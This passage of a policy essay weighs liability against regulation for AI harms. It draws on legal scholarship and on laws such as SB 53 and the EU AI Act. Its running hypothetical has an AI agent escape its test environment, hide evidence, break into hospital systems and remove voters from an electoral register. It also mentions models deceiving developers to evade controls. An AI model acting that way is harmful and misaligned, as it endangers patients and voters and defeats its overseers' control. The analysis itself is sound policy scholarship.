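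The worst case is an attack that the commission discovers only after the vote, when it has no backup of the voter roll. Nobody could then say how many voters the agent had removed or compare that number with the margin of victory. A court would have to rely on statistical estimates and complaints from people turned away at the polls, and the losing side could dispute both. If the new government had already replaced the judges or the commission's members, there might be no authority that both sides would trust to order another vote.

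## Prevention

If the electoral commission had kept a daily copy of its register on a computer with no network connection, it would not have to rebuild the list from tax files. The copy might cost $200,000 a year, whereas a new election for 40 million voters could cost $400 million. Few people would object to such a precaution. It is harder to decide when the law should require an AI developer to take precautions, or forbid an activity altogether, instead of letting the developer go ahead and pay for any damage.

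### Three kinds of legal rule

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe three ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court or an official. Under a rule of inalienability, the owner may not sell it. All three can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell, the government can take it for a road and pay the market price, and a court may refuse to enforce a sale she agreed to while drunk.

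Liability rules are useful when bargaining would fail. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a town whose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million. Both sides could gain, but each owner has a reason to hold out for more, and if the average demand rises above $10,000, there will be no park. The town can avoid this by taking the land at an officially set price. Bargaining also fails for accidents, because a driver cannot negotiate before each journey with everyone he might hit.

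If a thief takes a $500 bicycle and then offers the owner $500, he is only guessing what it was worth to her, when he could have asked. Calabresi and Melamed think the penalty for theft has to exceed the value of the goods, because otherwise anyone could turn a property rule into a liability rule by taking first and paying later.

An AI developer is somewhere between the driver and the thief. It may know that its agent could break into computers, but not whose, so it cannot ask the owners for permission. A liability rule therefore seems reasonable for the $20 billion of property in the hospital-and-register example, if the developer can pay.

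For the election, a property rule would require the consent of every voter. If one in a million refused on principle, 40 of the 40 million voters would block the deal. A liability rule would require an official price, and no court has a good way to set one. Calabresi and Melamed argue that when a transaction harms outsiders in a way nobody can value objectively, the state must either ignore the harm or forbid the transaction. Democracies already forbid citizens to sell their votes at any price.

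This argument supports a ban on corrupting elections, but not necessarily a ban on AI agents. Calabresi and Melamed thought a ban on all pollution was unrealistic and suggested strict limits instead. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on releasing agents that lack certain safeguards.

They also noticed an option that lawyers had mostly overlooked, which is to let the neighbours stop a polluter if they compensate him. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered something like this in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb* (1972). A property developer had built homes towards an existing cattle feedlot. The court made the feedlot move but required the developer to pay for the move. A government could similarly pay an AI company to withdraw a useful model whose danger nobody could have foreseen.

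### Nozick on risky acts

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why the state should forbid a wrong if the wrongdoer will compensate the victim in full. Part of his answer is that full compensation only makes up the victim's loss, so the wrongdoer keeps all the gains. Suppose a developer could make $10 million by training a model on a hospital's records, and the hospital would accept anything above $1 million. If they negotiated, the hospital might get $5 million. If the developer takes the records and pays compensation afterward, the hospital gets $1 million and the developer keeps the other $9 million.

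Nozick's other main reason is fear. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, anyone may break a stranger's arm if he compensates the victim. Ten people a year have an arm broken, and each receives $20,000, which fully compensates them. The other 9,990 worry that they will be next. If each of them would pay $50 a year to stop worrying, the practice costs them $499,500 a year, more than twice what the victims receive, and they are owed no compensation because they haven't been physically harmed.

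The argument applies at least as well to elections. If any company could corrupt an election as long as it paid compensation afterwards, people would have reason to doubt every result, including the honest ones. Compensating the voters in one corrupted election would not help voters elsewhere who no longer knew whether to believe their own results.

Almost everything people do carries some risk to others, and a state that banned all such risks would have to ban driving. Nozick thought that a society could ban acts that were too dangerous, but should compensate people whom the ban put at a disadvantage. For example, if society stops a man with epilepsy from driving, even though he might never have a seizure at the wheel, it should help with the cost of getting around, but it owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

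Nozick was tentative about where to draw the line between bans that require compensation and bans that don't, and AI would make it hard to draw. A blind man who relies on an AI agent for his shopping, and loses it when a regulator withdraws all agents of that type, resembles the man with epilepsy. A company that wants to release an agent it knows is breaking into hospitals is closer to the roulette player. Most developers are probably somewhere between the two.

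### Shavell's four factors

Economists usually ask whether liability or safety regulation reduces harm at lower cost. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine the choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

#### Knowledge

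A company often knows more than the state about its own risks and how to reduce them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm after it happens. Because the company knows it will have to pay for any harm it causes, it works out in advance which precautions are worthwhile. A regulator, by contrast, has to know what the precautions cost and how well they work.

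This favours liability in the hospital case, because the developer knows its agent better than any official does and a court can at least roughly estimate the loss. The advantage largely disappears in the election case, because a court cannot measure the harm and the developer may know very little about how a country keeps its voter register. The commission knows much more, and a legislature can instruct it to keep an offline copy.

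#### Ability to pay

The developer fails this test for the hospital attack because it has $15 billion and the loss is $40 billion. It could easily pay the commission's $50 million and the removed voters' $80 million, but only because those claims leave out the main harm. We can therefore infer little from its solvency about whether liability would deter an attack on an election.

Shavell also considers a tax equal to the expected harm, which would work much like Trout's fee for the risk. But to tax the risk to an election this way, a state would first have to assign the election a monetary value.

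#### Escape from suit

The families and the hospitals have strong reasons to sue, although they may find it hard to trace an agent that hides evidence of its actions. The attack on the voter register might go unnoticed until the evidence was gone. Even if someone noticed, a voter whose name stayed on the list would probably lack standing to sue, and the officials with the power to sue might owe their jobs to the attack. This factor therefore supports regulation much more strongly for the register than for the hospitals.

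#### Administrative cost

Courts only have to act when something goes wrong. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes a negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation and lets courts examine behaviour in more detail. Suppose regulators inspect 1,000 AI systems a year at $200,000 each, or $200 million in total. If only two of the systems cause harm and each trial costs $5 million, the courts spend $10 million, even though they spend 25 times as much as the regulators on each system they examine.

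For most AI products, such as software that prints pharmacy labels, that saving is a good reason to act only after an accident. It matters less for a frontier agent. The expected harm from the hospital attack was $40 million a year, so an inspection that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $4 million, 20 times its cost.

On balance, the four factors favour some regulation for both the hospitals and the register. The hospitals need it mainly because the developer cannot pay for their losses. Regulation is also needed for the register because nobody can price the loss or sue for most of it. Shavell's 1984 article similarly concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and leave the typical tort mainly to liability.

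*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that knows little about individual companies can set a minimum standard that suits most of them. Liability then gives an unusually dangerous company a reason to do more than the minimum, provided it has assets to lose.

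### Irreparable harm

Judges have long had their own rule for when to prevent a harm instead of awarding compensation for it. English common-law courts mostly awarded money, while separate courts of equity ordered people to act or stop acting when money would not be enough. American courts still follow a version of this rule. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a permanent injunction must show an irreparable injury that damages cannot adequately remedy. The claimant must also show that the balance of hardships favours an injunction and that the injunction would not harm the public interest.

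Courts therefore have a legal ground for preventing a harm when compensation cannot remedy it. In *Amoco v. Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court observed that money can seldom remedy environmental damage. A federal appeal court reasoned similarly about voting in 2014, when it blocked parts of a North Carolina election law because nobody could rerun the election for voters the law had kept out. The Supreme Court suspended that order a week later without explaining why.

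In the hospital-and-register example, the deaths and the corrupted election are clearly irreparable. The loss of the scanners normally would not count as irreparable because the hospitals can replace them, although some courts treat a loss as irreparable if the defendant is too poor to pay. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock argued in 1990 that judges almost never refuse an injunction merely because damages would be enough, and that they refuse for other reasons, such as the burden on the defendant.

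Likelihood is the harder requirement to meet for AI harms. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a claimant who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Environmental groups, concerned that sonar might injure whales, had won restrictions on the Navy's use of it in training. The Court lifted the restrictions, partly because the Navy's need to train outweighed the harm the groups alleged.

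The attack in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. A judge would not call that likely, even though an economist would think it worth spending millions of dollars to prevent. A court is much more likely to act after a first incident, and the suits that LASST and California brought against OpenAI in 2026 both rely on the Hugging Face breach. Shavell describes an injunction as regulation started by a private person. Injunctions work well when potential victims can recognise the danger in advance, as neighbours of a leaking dam can, but the hospitals in the example had probably never heard of the agent.

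### Lessons from environmental law

Smuha argues that protection against harms to society should not depend on an injured person going to court. She proposes three mechanisms taken from EU environmental law.

One way to prevent these harms is public oversight. Before the authorities approve a motorway or a dam, someone has to assess its effect on the environment, and the public can comment. Smuha would require a similar assessment for AI that could affect democracy or the rule of law. A city that wanted to use AI to decide benefit claims would publish the assessment before buying the system, take comments, and let independent auditors check the system once it was in use.

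Smuha's second proposal is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency collects independent information about pollution and wildlife, and she suggests that a new or existing agency do the same for AI's effects on society. She admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than air quality. An agency could still track parts of it, such as how often appeals overturn automated decisions and how long people wait for a hearing.

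Finally, Smuha would give everyone procedural rights concerning AI, similar to those in the Aarhus Convention, an international environmental treaty. The convention lets people request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on certain decisions, and challenge some unlawful ones in court. Under Smuha's proposal, a citizen could challenge a public body for skipping its assessment, even if the AI system had never made a decision about them.

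This would remove much of the standing problem but would do little about the agent in the example. That agent belonged to a private developer and attacked the commission from outside, so there would have been no public decision to comment on or challenge. Smuha says policymakers should explore extending the rights to private systems that significantly affect society. Her examples are platforms that have become part of public life, but a frontier developer's decision to release an agent seems an equally good candidate.

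### Duties in current laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not need a licence or an outside audit before releasing a model. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

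As enacted, the law makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. So if an agent escaped and corrupted a voter register without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report the incident.

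New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure duties. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature first passed would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, the provision closest to prevention in the strict sense.

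In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law protects patients but does little to protect shared institutions.

The EU AI Act goes further in protecting institutions. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to society as a whole, so these duties cover a risk to elections even if nobody dies. Companies that follow the voluntary Code of Practice must also, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators examine their models. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

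The Act has other rules for high-risk uses of AI, which Smuha criticised in 2021, when they were still a proposal. She objected that citizens and campaign groups could not complain to the authorities. The final Act lets anyone complain without showing personal harm, but it gives them no general right to go to court. She also objected that the proposed ban on manipulative AI covered only physical or psychological harm. The final ban covers any significant harm, but only to a person or a group of people.

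The list of high-risk uses now includes systems meant to influence how people vote or to help judges decide cases. The duties for these uses apply from December 2027. An agent designed for office work would not be on the list, even if it later attacked a register.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the platform has properly assessed and reduced the risks it creates for elections. Approved researchers can also get access to platform data. These measures are close to Smuha's oversight and monitoring, but they cover what happens on platforms, not agents that break into government computers.

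| Law | Main preventive duties | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for staff who raise concerns | Persons and property |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Published safety plans, incident reports, an oversight office | Persons and property |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | A ban on selling AI therapy | Persons |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, possible withdrawal | Persons and institutions |
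| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Safety requirements, assessments by public bodies | Mostly persons, but also elections and courts for the uses listed |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, yearly audits, access for researchers | Persons and institutions |

The last column describes what each law aims at, but a law's effects may be wider than its aim. If a developer fears 51 deaths and so keeps an agent from escaping its test environment, it also keeps the agent away from the electoral register. Prevention has an advantage over compensation here because one precaution can protect both a hospital and an election without anyone having to put a monetary value on harm to either. This advantage disappears when the two harms require different precautions, since an agent that refuses to touch medical equipment may still edit a voter list.

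### Liability or regulation

Weil has argued that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) says that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. Liability would shift that risk to developers. Unlike safety rules, it does not require officials to know which precautions work. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, developers will pay little, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object to liability than to licensing.

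Weil accepts that liability has several limits. It does not reward safety research that every company can copy, so he would consider prizes and subsidies. It is also hard to apply to remote causes. If a leading developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the race makes everyone less careful, no court could reasonably hold that developer responsible for the accidents that follow. A developer might also move to a country with weaker rules, and a judgment from a court in the victims' country is worth little if the company has no assets there.

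Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence law as the best basis for lawsuits over frontier AI, but argues that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the harm they may have caused.

Suppose a developer suspects that its agent committed a series of unsolved break-ins. An investigation would cost $1 million and probably confirm it, and the victims would then claim $80 million. If the developer does nothing, there is a 5% chance that someone else will trace the break-ins to it, so its expected cost is only $4 million. Unless finding the fault would save it a lot in future claims, the developer has a strong financial reason not to investigate.

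Every industry has this problem, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is especially serious in AI because the companies that build the models have so much of the expertise. The public depends on these companies to discover dangers that nobody yet understands.

He also worries about how a company behaves after a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $15 billion faces a $20 billion judgment. A new project has a 20% chance of earning $30 billion and an 80% chance of doing another $10 billion of damage. The project loses $2 billion on average, but the owners may well pursue it because they will be left with nothing if they stay cautious and with $25 billion if it succeeds.

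Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages for developers that failed to investigate, to disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for some of these failures. In the break-in example, though, tripling the damages would raise the cost of doing nothing only from $4 million to $12 million. Damages would have to be multiplied by about 20 before investigating became cheaper than doing nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks such changes are unlikely to be enough, and that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, with someone independent checking the work.

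He has changed his mind since a 2024 newspaper article, in which he preferred to build on tort law because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing.

Weil's best reply is that regulators also depend on what developers choose to tell them. A company that hides evidence from claimants has similar reasons to hide it from an inspector who could withdraw its product. That is a good argument against relying on voluntary reports, but a weaker one against an inspector who can test the model directly. The choice is easier in the case of the register, because Weil himself doubts that election interference would lead to a successful claim.

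### Objections to prevention

#### Regulators know too little

A rule may become useless within months if developers change how they build their models. Officials may also require an elaborate test that a dangerous model can pass, leaving the public to pay for a test that gives them a false sense of safety.

Regulators do not always need to understand the model, however. An official who knows nothing about neural networks can require that agents in a hacking test have no route to the internet, or that hospitals keep life-support equipment on a separate network. Regulators can also require reports, which can reduce the ignorance that makes other rules risky. These are reasons to start with tests, reports and access for inspectors, and to add detailed technical rules only when there is evidence that they work.

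#### Mistakes forgo benefits

Suppose an AI system for reading scans would save 300 lives a year, but has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed. An audit certain to find the flaw would save 100 lives on average. If the audit took six months, 150 people would die waiting for the system, so the audit would do more harm than good. If it took two months, 50 would die, and the audit would be worthwhile.

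Officials may get this balance wrong because the public will blame them for the 2,000 deaths but may never hear about the 150. Regulators can correct for this by setting deadlines, publishing estimates of the harm a delay would cause, and letting doctors use the system in a few hospitals while the audit continues. The case for delay is stronger when the harm would be permanent, as with a seizure of power, because a delayed product can still go on sale later.

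#### Preventive powers can be abused

A government with the power to block dangerous AI could also use that power against AI it dislikes. A Minnesota law once let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials used it against a Minneapolis paper that had accused them of protecting gangsters. The US Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). An official with the power to license chatbots could suppress criticism in a similar way, which would harm the public order that the power was supposed to protect.

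A precise rule, such as a ban on altering a voter register without the electoral commission's permission, leaves much less room for interpretation than a vague one. Courts can review each decision, and emergency powers can expire unless parliament renews them.

Weil points out that liability is a weak restraint on government officials, who are often immune from lawsuits and care more about politics than damages. The prospect of paying compensation would not deter a defence minister planning to seize power. Weil thinks government use of AI will probably need other restraints, such as AI systems designed to obey the law. These would protect the public from the state if, for example, the minister's AI soldiers refused an unlawful order to close parliament.

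#### Companies can capture the rules

Regulated companies have more money than the public and more interest in the details of regulation, so they may come to control their regulators. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US agency that policed safety on offshore rigs also collected the government's revenue from drilling. The government split up the agency afterwards. Large AI developers might also welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

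The outside experts may not be fully independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the organisations that test frontier models, and that many of these people probably still own shares in their former employers. The testers also need the developers' permission to examine the models, so they could lose access if they write a harsh report.

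A legal right of access would remove that threat, and a levy on the whole industry could pay the testers, so that no developer chose or paid its own. Smuha's procedural rights would also help, because they would let a citizen or campaign group challenge a public authority that had stopped doing its job. Companies can also lobby for limits on liability, so they could still influence the law if regulation were abandoned. It seems safer to keep both regulation and liability, and to let victims sue even when a developer has followed every rule. A company that had persuaded its regulator to accept a weak standard would still have to defend that standard in court.
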